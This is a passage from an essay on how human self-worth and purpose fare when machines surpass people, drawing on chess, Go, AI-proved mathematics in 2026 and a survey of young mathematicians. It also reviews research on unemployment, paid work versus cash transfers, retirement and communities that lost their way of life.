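Good teachers help people and leave them more confident. Bandura showed how in the 1970s, when he treated people who were terrified of snakes. The therapist handled the snake first, then helped the patient touch it, and gradually helped less until the patient could hold it alone. Patients who had handled the snake became more confident than those who had only watched. Taking the snake away would have brought faster relief but left the patients just as frightened of snakes.

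So help builds self-efficacy when learners do the difficult part themselves and can see that they did it. That fits the results for people who asked AI for hints or explanations, although there is little evidence that these uses raise confidence, as opposed to protecting skill. In *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026), students who practised maths with a computer tutor were no more confident afterwards than students who practised on paper. A superintelligence could presumably teach better than that tutor, since it would know exactly how much help each student needed.

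But an AI teacher only helps a pupil who wants the ability itself. Contractor and Reyes point out that once AI can write an essay, a student's own work no longer makes the essay any better, so she has less reason to put effort into it. If superintelligence works as hoped, she wouldn't need the grade or the job either. A boy who just wanted to hear a particular song would have no reason to learn the guitar, even if AI could teach him better than any human ever had.

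## What happened where machines already lead: chess, Go and mathematics

Millions of people play chess because they enjoy playing it themselves, even though a free program on their phones could beat the world champion. Machines have now overtaken the best people at chess, at Go and, during 2026, at proving famous theorems. These fields show how people react, over months or decades, to a machine that outdoes them at something they have built their lives around. But each of these machines leads in far fewer things than a superintelligence would, so the people they beat could still take pride in something else.

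### Chess since Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov took it badly and suspected that a human player had secretly helped the machine. But he kept playing, and was still ranked first in the world when he retired from professional chess in 2005.

Chess has become more popular since Kasparov's defeat. Chess.com, the biggest online chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, though many of those accounts are probably idle. Professional chess has survived too. Gukesh Dommaraju, who was born nine years after Kasparov's defeat, became world champion in December 2024 at the age of 18. Online broadcasts of such matches often include a bar beside the board that shows a computer's assessment of who is winning. Viewers still admire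 grandmasters, even though they can see at once when one has missed something.

Two customs protect chess players from comparison with machines. Players get a rating from their results against other people, so a woman who climbs from 1,200 to 1,500 knows she has improved, however well computers play. The rules also forbid a computer's help during a game, so people see a player who consults his phone as a cheat, not as someone who has found a better way to play. In Suits's terms, this ban is one more rule against the easy way of reaching the goal.

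So chess is good evidence that people can go on enjoying something a machine does better. It is weaker evidence about their self-worth, because membership figures don't show what players think of themselves, and under the game's customs players mostly aren't compared with machines.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Lee Sedol lost four of his five games against AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He told The New York Times in 2024 that losing had felt like the collapse of his whole world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also fallen out with the Korean professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

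Lee is the closest real-life case to Nozick's villager. He still played Go as well as ever, but being the best human player no longer meant what it had. Few other players could lose this, since few were ever going to be the best. Some other top players reacted differently. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, wept during his last game against AlphaGo in 2017, but he kept playing and won more international titles. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo five months before Lee did. He then helped its makers test it, and said it had changed how he saw the game.

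Human play also improved. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professional Go players made better moves after AlphaGo than before, and more often made moves nobody had tried. They suggested that the machines had prompted players to break with tradition. This fits the evidence that people can learn from AI and keep what they learn.

Lee's complaint was almost the opposite of what Shin's team found. He said he had learned Go as an art and that people's awe at originality had largely gone. Both accounts could be true, because Shin's team measured moves and Lee was talking about how it felt to make them. A player who finds a brilliant opening by studying a computer's analysis has played better than his teachers did, but he may not feel that the idea was his.

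### Mathematics from May to November 2026

Mathematicians had much less warning. In February 2026, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He had not seen a plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog agreed but warned that this could change quickly.

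| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 May | An OpenAI model disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Fable disproves the Jacobian conjecture |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 372 results at once, including the Unique Games Conjecture |
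| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |
| 23 November | Anthropic, and then OpenAI, prove that VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem |

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart. Points in a straight line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A cleverly scaled grid does a little better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than that:

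- Erdős's conjecture: at most *n*^(1 + *e*) pairs, where *e* shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows
- the new result: at least *n*^(1 + 0.014) pairs, for infinitely many values of *n*

The model proved that a suitable fixed number exists, and the mathematician Will Sawin worked out that 0.014 is one. People could still follow the argument well enough to improve it. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the result included comments by mathematicians who had checked the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes".

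By autumn, machines were producing proofs faster than people could read them. The Navier-Stokes problem is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, and a machine proof showed that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson put the cost of computing the solution at $15 million or more and thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood its 166 pages. According to his *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof of that hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is 17.4 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed by computer the next day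 that every step was valid.

The news surprised even the experts. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on how young mathematicians have reacted. Mathematicians had less warning than Kasparov, who had watched chess computers improve for years before he lost to one.

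### A survey of young mathematicians

The best figures come from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey published in late October 2026 by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had planned to survey only their own department and write to its staff about the trouble AI was causing, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions. In total, 268 graduate students and postdocs answered anonymously, almost all of them before OpenAI's release of 6 October. Romero (2026) gives the main results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

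| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The survey also asked how people would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on. Of the 268, 86 said they would be very unhappy and six said very happy. This question comes closest to testing whether being outthought hurts, but only about a third of the sample chose the most unhappy answer. Pride may also not be the only reason for their unhappiness, since a student whose problem is solved by AI may lose a thesis too.

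People chose whether to answer the questionnaire, and those who were upset about AI had more reason to fill it in and send it to friends who felt the same. If people whose chances of staying had fallen were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would supply about 70% of the answers even if they made up only 44% of young mathematicians (44 × 3 = 132, against 56 from the rest). So the true share could be well under half and still be large. A lower chance of staying also doesn't mean that someone will leave. A postdoc who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% sure gave the same answer as one who had already applied to train for another career.

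The written comments give more detail about what had upset people. DeepTech reports that some supervisors answered doctoral students' questions by telling them to ask the AI. Professors had repeatedly sent one young researcher AI proofs to check. Woodruff told Scientific American about a young colleague who felt useless, and DeepTech reports that such feelings are fairly common among young scholars. Few of the chatbot users in the Elon University poll felt that way, but most of them were not training for a job at which AI had just outperformed the best people in the world.

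Besides comparing unfavourably with the machine, the student who hears "ask the AI" has lost a way of getting to know her supervisor, who used to explain things to her because nobody else could. Dan Williams predicted that better tools would weaken ties between people in this way, and in this example they have, even though the student and supervisor both still have their posts.

### What established mathematicians say about themselves

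The Brookings Institution's guess in 1960 that scientists would suffer most from meeting superior beings looks fairly good so far, but mathematicians have reacted in very different ways. Jordana Cepelewicz, who wrote *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) for Quanta Magazine, attended a talk at Berkeley two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and staff that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist", and they angrily kept interrupting. She found optimism in some of what mathematicians were writing online, but grief, confusion and fear in much of it. Jeremy Avigad, writing *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) as a guest post for Tao's blog a few days before her article appeared, called the tone of the community's responses "generally positive and encouraging". He was reading blogs by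 mathematicians who had had time to compose themselves, while she was with an audience that had just heard the news.

Aaronson told MIT students that people like him should get over themselves, and he has now had to try to follow that advice. A week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, he wrote that he never expected to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", and that if he proved any more, it would be for enjoyment or to teach somebody something. He sounds fairly calm about this, but when he puts his children to bed, he feels in the pit of his stomach the question of what future they can have. His 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had about two weeks left. By late November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he was drinking more than he normally would, though he described himself as thirsty rather than sad.

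The loss was more personal for his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, it is too hard for computers in general to find answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give. When OpenAI released its proof, their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. She called its central construction "alien craziness" and still suspected that a more natural proof existed. But she also imagined that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check.

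Those messages show that she was still thinking hard about the problem the day it was solved and had opinions about how to do it better, which is nearly the opposite of feeling incapable. Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once, and he saw two consolations for her. The first was that she had always believed the conjecture, when many colleagues doubted it, and had turned out to be right. The second was that everyone else who cared about solving such problems was now in the same position. This second consolation supports Nozick's remark that people don't judge themselves by what they all share, and counts against his story about the village.

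In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker describes himself as angry, in mourning and excited. He would be thrilled to freeze the present moment, because AI helps him understand ideas that interest him, but he expects it to become as creative as the best human mathematicians. He quotes a story from the poet Rumi, as remembered by his colleague Mohammad Ghomi. A poor man finds a puddle of rainwater in the desert and carries a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad. The caliph fills the jug with gold, but has his servants take the man home past the Tigris. In some versions, the man throws his jug into the river.

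The caliph is as benevolent as anyone could ask, and the man is better off than when he arrived. He is hurt only by learning how much water there is, which the gold does not change. If some mathematicians feel as he did, money and kindness would not be enough to prevent the hurt.

Baker's colleague Josephine Yu is instead grieving the loss of human company in mathematics. When she reads a paper, she marvels at the people who had the ideas, and when she does research she feels part of a conversation that has lasted thousands of years. She expects that conversation to be mostly between machines from now on. A theorem found by AI gives her less joy, just as she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band. She also thinks AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation", including her daughter's. She doesn't suggest that she has become a worse mathematician or thinks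 less of herself. She would presumably miss the company even if the machines were only as good as people.

Alpöge helped Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis by steering the work towards a promising approach, and then Claude far outpaced him. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that it was natural to feel the proof was an end, and for him "a loss of a principal guiding light". Yet he sounds delighted, and says the AI left him in awe. He works for the company that made Claude and has his name on a very famous result, so being outpaced was easier for him than it would be for most people. Still, his statement shows that someone can watch a machine surpass him at the thing he loves most and mainly feel wonder.

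### Who can afford to be philosophical?

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks everyone, including experts, will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), another guest post on Tao's blog, he remembers fellow undergraduates who understood new ideas more slowly than the top students. Almost all of them gave up on research. People who stayed in the field had rarely felt unable to keep up, or had overcome the feeling by working hard.

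Sahai's classmates are a useful precedent because no machine was involved. They could do the mathematics, but they concluded from the comparison that they should do something else. Sahai hopes his colleagues won't draw the same conclusion, because he thinks people should understand what AI discovers before they act on it. If an AI designed a huge fusion power station on unfamiliar principles, he would want communities of people to know why it was safe before anyone built it. Although this wouldn't make mathematicians feel any quicker, it would give them a reason to keep working, which is to preserve human agency.

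Tao said in *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'*, a New York Times profile (Bumiller, 2026), that senior academics like him are less threatened than people starting out. He was also too numb to be amazed any more, and wondered whether the shock would hit him later. In November he told an audience at Harvard that the field's future was quite bright, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. He advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches, but does the mathematics himself.

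His advice assumes that somebody will pay the students to do mathematics by hand. In *What should we tell our students?* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who has tenure and says he is hopeful, prints a letter from an undergraduate who feels "lost in life completely" and no longer knows the meaning of life. The student asks first whether academic mathematics will have room for people who have passion but aren't the brightest, and then whether AI will surpass people at research within five to ten years. The student has lacked confidence and direction for a couple of months, which comes close to demoralisation as clinicians describe it. But the letter doesn't show how much of this would remain if the student were guaranteed a job.

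Many of the survey's respondents have similar fears. Nearly 70% worried that money for basic mathematics was moving to private AI companies. One suggested that a university might compare the $40,000 a year it spends on a postdoc with the $2,000 it would spend on AI for a professor. About 17% were paying $200 a month out of their own stipends for the best version of ChatGPT, mostly for fear of falling behind. None of this would happen in the benevolent case. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at Bristol, has tried to find out how much such circumstances matter with his *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), which asks people about their place in the profession and the economy as well as their feelings. It isn't meant to be rigorous, but it asks for the right information.

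One question in the MIT survey helps separate the fears. Some senior mathematicians expect that people will spend their time on "proof digestion", turning AI's proofs into explanations that others can understand. More than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. If they cared only about having a job, they should have been more willing to accept this one. But some of them doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion, or thought AI would soon do that too, which makes the result less clear.

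Tenured mathematicians seem a better test in one respect, since their incomes are nearly as safe as everyone's would be in the benevolent case. Aaronson, Baker, Yu and Tao write about grief, anger and fear for the young, and hardly at all about feeling incapable. That is mildly encouraging, though it comes from a few people who chose to speak. These mathematicians also proved theorems when only people could, and a graduate student whom machines surpass before her first theorem will have no such record. So even if researchers found that students suffer more than professors, they couldn't be sure that a guaranteed income would close the gap.

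Disputes about credit also make mathematicians' reactions harder to interpret. Baker is angry that OpenAI may have acted unethically in beating a rival team to the Navier-Stokes problem, though he doesn't take sides on what happened. The solution also feels like a loss to him, partly because much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who contributed key ideas to it. In September, more than 7,200 mathematicians signed a declaration telling AI companies not to treat open problems merely as tests for their models. The signatories object to companies that want to win, which a mathematician can do without feeling any less clever.

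### A shock of months and an adjustment of decades

Chess players have had 29 years to get used to machines, while mathematicians have had a few months. Frank thought most demoralisation passes, so by 2030 the autumn of 2026 may look like an unusually bad time. Baker is cautiously optimistic, partly because he expects mathematicians to carry on even if computers do mathematics better, just as people still play chess.

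But part of the adjustment in chess and Go may have happened because different people now play. Gukesh took up chess when computers were already ahead, and anyone who couldn't bear that could choose a different game. Lee had started before computers led at Go, and he left. If most of today's unhappy mathematics students left and were replaced by people who never expected to be first, surveys in 2040 might find a contented profession. That would be good news for the newcomers and for people born after a superintelligence arrived, who would never have known anything else. But it would be little evidence that those who left had recovered. Everyone alive when a superintelligence arrived would be in Lee's position, and few of them could find another field where machines weren't ahead.

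Mathematicians also have no stable situation to adjust to. Hairer was confident that language models had no new ideas, and within nine months there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Howlett's Scientific American report, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Tao had already told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had caused a crisis in the field's values and practices. Each later result made an earlier consolation harder to maintain. One lasting defeat might be easier to live with than a series of new ones. If so, the years before superintelligence could be harder on people's self-worth than the years after it, as Festinger's theory also suggests.

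### A game can start again

The most important difference between mathematics and games like chess and Go is that a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. When a computer wins a game of chess, people can still play the next one. After 6 October, a mathematician who was a month away from one of OpenAI's 372 results could still finish her proof, but she could no longer be the first to settle the question.

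Mathematicians also can't keep machines out by agreement, as chess players can. One research group in the survey described a visitor who discussed a problem with them at the whiteboard, after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, he emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI. He would have been disqualified in chess, but his proof was still valid, even if the group resented him. Respondents said they had become wary of talking about unfinished work, even over tea.

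On the other hand, much of pure mathematics is closer to a game than the search for a cure is. Baker quotes Tao's explanation that mathematicians set problems mostly because the effort to solve them tends to produce new ideas, not because they desperately want the answers. An AI that simply delivers the answer can spoil this. Unlike a patient waiting for a cure, a mathematician may care very much how the result was found. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, reports a view he hears throughout the field, that proofs always stood in for the real goal of human understanding. A machine that produces proofs nobody understands leaves most of that goal unmet.

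More than half of the young mathematicians surveyed said they would leave if their work consisted of understanding what AI had found. Their reasons for choosing mathematics suggest that this work ought to suit them very well, since they ranked understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems. AI could give them more to understand than they could get through in a lifetime.

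One of them explained why by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. Baker similarly thinks that many mathematicians value the sense of illumination that comes with proving or discovering something new. A chess player can have her own version of that feeling in a position that no one has reached before. A mathematician can still work through a problem that AI has solved, and some will do so gladly, but she will know before she starts that a proof already exists.

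## How people fare when their work is not needed

A mathematician who works through a problem that AI has already solved usually still has a salary, students and colleagues. Other people lost far more when a factory closed or a law barred them from working, and nobody needed anything they could do. Their lives are the closest available evidence about redundancy, but it is useful only if researchers can separate the loss of purpose from the loss of income.

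### A village without a factory

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, grew up around a flax mill that became a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929. Two years later a team of psychologists came to study what long unemployment had done to the villagers, and Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in *Marienthal* (1933). Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments. They were so poor that when a dog disappeared, its owner no longer bothered to report it.

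The team kept records on 478 families in Marienthal and collected timesheets from 80 people, according to the website Migrant Knowledge (2020). Villagers had more time to read than ever but borrowed fewer library books. Once-busy clubs emptied, except for those that offered a financial benefit, such as a cycling club whose members got insurance. Most villagers became apathetic, although many Marxists at the time had expected unemployed workers to rebel.

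Money explains much of this. Jahoda and colleagues sorted about a hundred families by how they were coping. The families they called unbroken had around 34 schillings a month per person (counting a child as less than one adult), while those in despair or apathetic had between 19 and 25.

But one observation suggests that being needed mattered too. The researchers hid and timed people crossing the main street, and found that men were slower than women and stopped more often. The women were just as poor, but they had households to run, and the book describes them as unpaid rather than unemployed. This is only a hint, because housework would give the women a reason to hurry however they felt.

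### What work supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory. People take jobs for the money, she argued, but a job also supplies five things that they need and rarely notice:

- time structure, which gives the day and week a shape
- regular contact with people outside the family
- shared purpose, the sense of being useful to others
- status
- activity, because most people do less when nobody expects anything of them

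She thought that hobbies and volunteering could supply some of these but seldom enough.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies that bear on the theory. The first column of figures below shows how much less of each thing unemployed people have than employed people, in standard deviations. The second shows how much better a person's mental health tends to be, also in standard deviations, if she has one standard deviation more of that thing and the same amount of the others. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how much the lack of each thing contributes to the distress of unemployment.

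| What a job supplies | Shortfall among unemployed people | Link with mental health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The products add up to a little under half a standard deviation. Money accounts for about a third of that and shared purpose for about a sixth. The calculation assumes that these things affect mental health and not the reverse, but a depressed person may well believe he is useless when he isn't. It also probably understates how much redundancy would harm people's sense of purpose, because unemployed people today can still be useful to their children or neighbours.

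The total is close to the gap researchers find when they measure distress directly. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by 0.51 standard deviations. If distress follows a bell curve, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 69% of people with jobs. Some of the studies followed people over time or used natural experiments, and these suggest that unemployment causes much of the distress. A newer and smaller review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), used only studies that followed people over time. It found a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, which would reduce the 69% to about 58%, and rated the evidence as low in certainty. Symptoms also eased once people found work again.

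Even on the higher estimate, most unemployed people do not have psychological problems. Paul and Moser found such problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of employed people.

The evidence is less clear on how much a generous income would help. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak protection for people who lose their jobs, which suggests that money reduces the harm. But an earlier review of 104 studies, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), found that the level of unemployment benefits made no difference to mental health. Neither review could include a country where people lost no income when they lost their jobs.

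### Paid work or the same money without it

One woman in Marienthal said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and "not only for the money". *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her and describes an experiment that tested whether work benefits people beyond the pay. The participants lived in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The law barred the refugees from formal jobs, and the men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle. A screening test classed 78% of the participants as depressed.

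The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked for at least two weeks, about 30% of them women. They divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- 165 people in a control group received 50 taka ($0.60) a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- 165 people in a cash group received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for answering the same survey.
- 415 people in a work group received 150 taka for each day they worked, usually three days a week, so they also earned about 450 taka.

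In the camps, 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week. To earn it, workers went round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or queuing for rations. They made tally marks on a sheet of pictures, so they didn't need to be able to read. The job took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organisations wanted better information about how refugees spent their time.

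| Improvement compared with the control group | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index of seven measures | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The figures for the separate measures are in standard deviations. Work clearly helped more than cash on every measure in the table except life satisfaction, which both improved. Refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others, which is about the size of the job's effect on depression. But at the end of the eight weeks, about 74% of the workers still tested as depressed, compared with 84% of the control group.

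This is the cleanest test so far of what work gives people besides income. In ordinary surveys, people with jobs may have higher well-being because they were healthier before they were hired, or because they have more money. This study dealt with both problems by assigning people to work or not at random and paying both groups the same. The two groups also spent their money in similar ways. Having a job was not enough by itself, because workers' well-being dropped by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each day since they had last worked.

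The refugees seemed to know that the work was good for them. After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers another week, and about two-thirds were willing to do it without pay. More than half of the workers still chose unpaid work when they could instead have earned 200 taka by answering a short survey.

Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason. Giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, and the job didn't noticeably change how much people socialised. The best clue came from asking people to rate their own value to their family on a scale where the person who brought most value was a 10. Compared with men in the control group, men in the work group rated themselves higher, and men who received the same money without working rated themselves slightly lower. Work and cash had similar effects among women, but the study had too few women to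 be sure that they differ from men.

That supports the redundancy argument's claim that people want to make a difference to those around them. It is also evidence against the idea that a monthly payment from the AI would be enough. But the experiment didn't test redundancy itself, because all the workers believed that somebody wanted their tallies. To find out whether feeling useful was what helped them, researchers would need another group who did the same rounds for the same pay but knew that a drone had already counted everybody.

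Hussam and colleagues also note that the refugees could have organised something similar for themselves, but hadn't. This counts against the hope that people with nothing they have to do will invent tasks and be just as happy. But these refugees were poor, confined and recently bereaved, and had far fewer ways to occupy themselves than a retired teacher with a garden, a piano and a bus pass.

### Lottery winners and a guaranteed income

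People who receive a lot of money in ordinary circumstances seem to be fine. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and compared people who had won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect wore off. Happiness and mental health rose by less than half as much, and those increases could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that winners became aimless.

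But most winners kept working and cut their hours only modestly, partly because few could afford to cut them further. A $400,000 prize was less than a third of what a typical household in the study could expect to live on for the rest of its members' lives. So the study shows that wealth doesn't demoralise people who still have jobs, but it offers little evidence about people whose work nobody needs.

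Trials of a basic income have the same limitation. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied a programme that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Its recipients worked one to two hours a week less and mostly spent the time on leisure, with no noticeable increase in time spent on their children, exercise or self-improvement. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they felt much the same as the comparison group.

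They also came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, according to *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the study. This counts against the idea that people stop caring about work as soon as they can afford to. Still, three years of partial income is a poor guide to a lifetime without any need to work, and these people knew that the payments would end.

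### Pensioners and the eight-hour week

Retired people are a better test, because most of them live permanently without paid work and few are ashamed of it. In the studies that Paul and colleagues combined, retired people fell even further below people in work on Jahoda's five things than unemployed people did. They had much less contact and activity than people in work, and their sense of shared purpose was 0.56 standard deviations lower. But their status was only 0.16 lower, compared with 0.94 lower for unemployed people. If people needed a job to supply all five things, retired people should be about as unhappy as unemployed people.

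In 2014, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Retirement hardly changed their days, since they had no job to leave, but it did change what other people expected of them. An unemployed man of 64 is not doing what he and his neighbours think he should, but once he is a pensioner at 66, nobody expects him to work. This finding fits Frank's account of demoralisation, which depends on failing to meet expectations. It may be the best evidence that people can cope with not being needed once nobody blames them for it.

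Pensioners have other advantages, though. Most can look back on decades of useful work, and many look after grandchildren or run the local choir. Someone born after a superintelligence arrived would have no career to remember, and the AI might be better than they are at looking after children.

People may also need less work than they think. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, tracked changes in working hours and mental health among almost 85,000 people in the UK between 2009 and 2018. On a 36-point mental health scale, unemployed men gained 1.1 points when they took a job of up to eight hours a week and 1.8 when they took a full-time job. Women gained 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively. Working up to one day a week brought men about 60% of the benefit of full-time work, and women about 80%.

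There were exceptions. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction improved clearly only at 20 to 24 hours. But among people who already had jobs, hours made little difference. *What matters more for employees' mental health* (Wang, Kamerāde and Burchell, 2022) found that the quality of a job mattered more than its hours, and that meaningful work was especially important.

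This is encouraging if some human work survives, because a person who is needed one day a week may be nearly as well off as one who is needed all week. But losing that last day could matter more than losing the other four, since by far the biggest difference in the UK figures is between some work and none. In deep redundancy, people would have no work.

### After the buffalo

Amodei suggested that hunter-gatherers might have been wrong to think that life without hunting would be meaningless. The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, had hunted buffalo, but by the mid-1880s the buffalo were almost gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government had stopped their wars with other tribes. Their chief Plenty Coups later said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing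 happened."

The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about what that last sentence could mean. Plenty Coups himself went on to take up farming and travel to Washington to defend Crow land, but Lear suggests that nothing could happen any longer in the sense that had mattered to the Crow. A warrior used to win honour by planting his coup-stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat behind it. After the wars ended he could still plant a stick, but it took no courage because no enemy would be trying to get past it. Cooking a meal had once helped people get ready for a hunt or a battle, and now it only fed them.

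On Lear's account, the Crow had lost the ideas by which they told whether a life was going well. This is a deeper loss than unemployment. A weaver in Marienthal still knew what a good life was, but couldn't have one because the factory had closed. A superintelligence could have an effect similar to the Crow's loss on anyone who thinks a good man is one who provides for his family. He could still earn money, but that would no longer count as providing if his family already had everything they needed.

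Lear's book is nevertheless hopeful. He admires Plenty Coups for trusting that his people would find a good way to live, although no one could yet say what it would be. Lear calls this radical hope and argues that it was reasonable, not just wishful. Optimists about AI may need something like it, since they often can't say how people will spend their time either.

In 1998, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde published a study of why some communities recover better than others. They looked at youth suicide in nearly 200 Indigenous (First Nations) communities in British Columbia. Suicide was far more common among young people in these communities than among other Canadians, but more than half of the communities had no youth suicides in the years they studied.

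That fact alone proves little, because many of the communities were small. A community with 100 young people and a very high suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year would average half a suicide over five years, so about six in ten such communities would have none by chance. Stronger evidence comes from Chandler and Lalonde's count of how many of six things each community had, including self-government, a land claim, control of its own schools and health services, and buildings for cultural activities. The more of these a community had, the lower its youth suicide rate tended to be, and those with all six had no youth suicides.

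Most items on that list concern who is in charge. Chandler and Lalonde saw them as signs that a community was preserving its past and taking control of its future, which they thought helped young people feel that they had a future themselves. If they are right, the study is more about having control than about being needed. It also raises a problem for AI that works as hoped, because people would be tempted to hand over their schools and clinics to an AI that ran them better. But the causation could run the other way, since a community in less distress finds it easier to set up its own school.

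The comparison with superintelligence has severe limits, because the Crow and the First Nations lost far more than the need for their work. Settlers and governments took their land, epidemics killed many of them, and officials banned ceremonies and sent children to boarding schools meant to stamp out their languages. Any of these could cause despair in people who had plenty of useful work. If superintelligence worked as hoped, people would keep their land, languages and children, and they could still hunt buffalo, though they wouldn't need to. These histories show that a people can lose its whole way of life and its sense of purpose together, but they can't show how much purpose people would lose if they kept everything else.

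### When everyone is redundant at once

Almost all this evidence is about people who were out of work while others still had jobs. If a superintelligence made everyone redundant at once, nobody could look down on anyone else for having no job. Status accounts for about a quarter of the distress in the rough calculation above, so the relief might be considerable. Using British data, the economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people were less unhappy if many others in their region, or their own partners, were also out of work.

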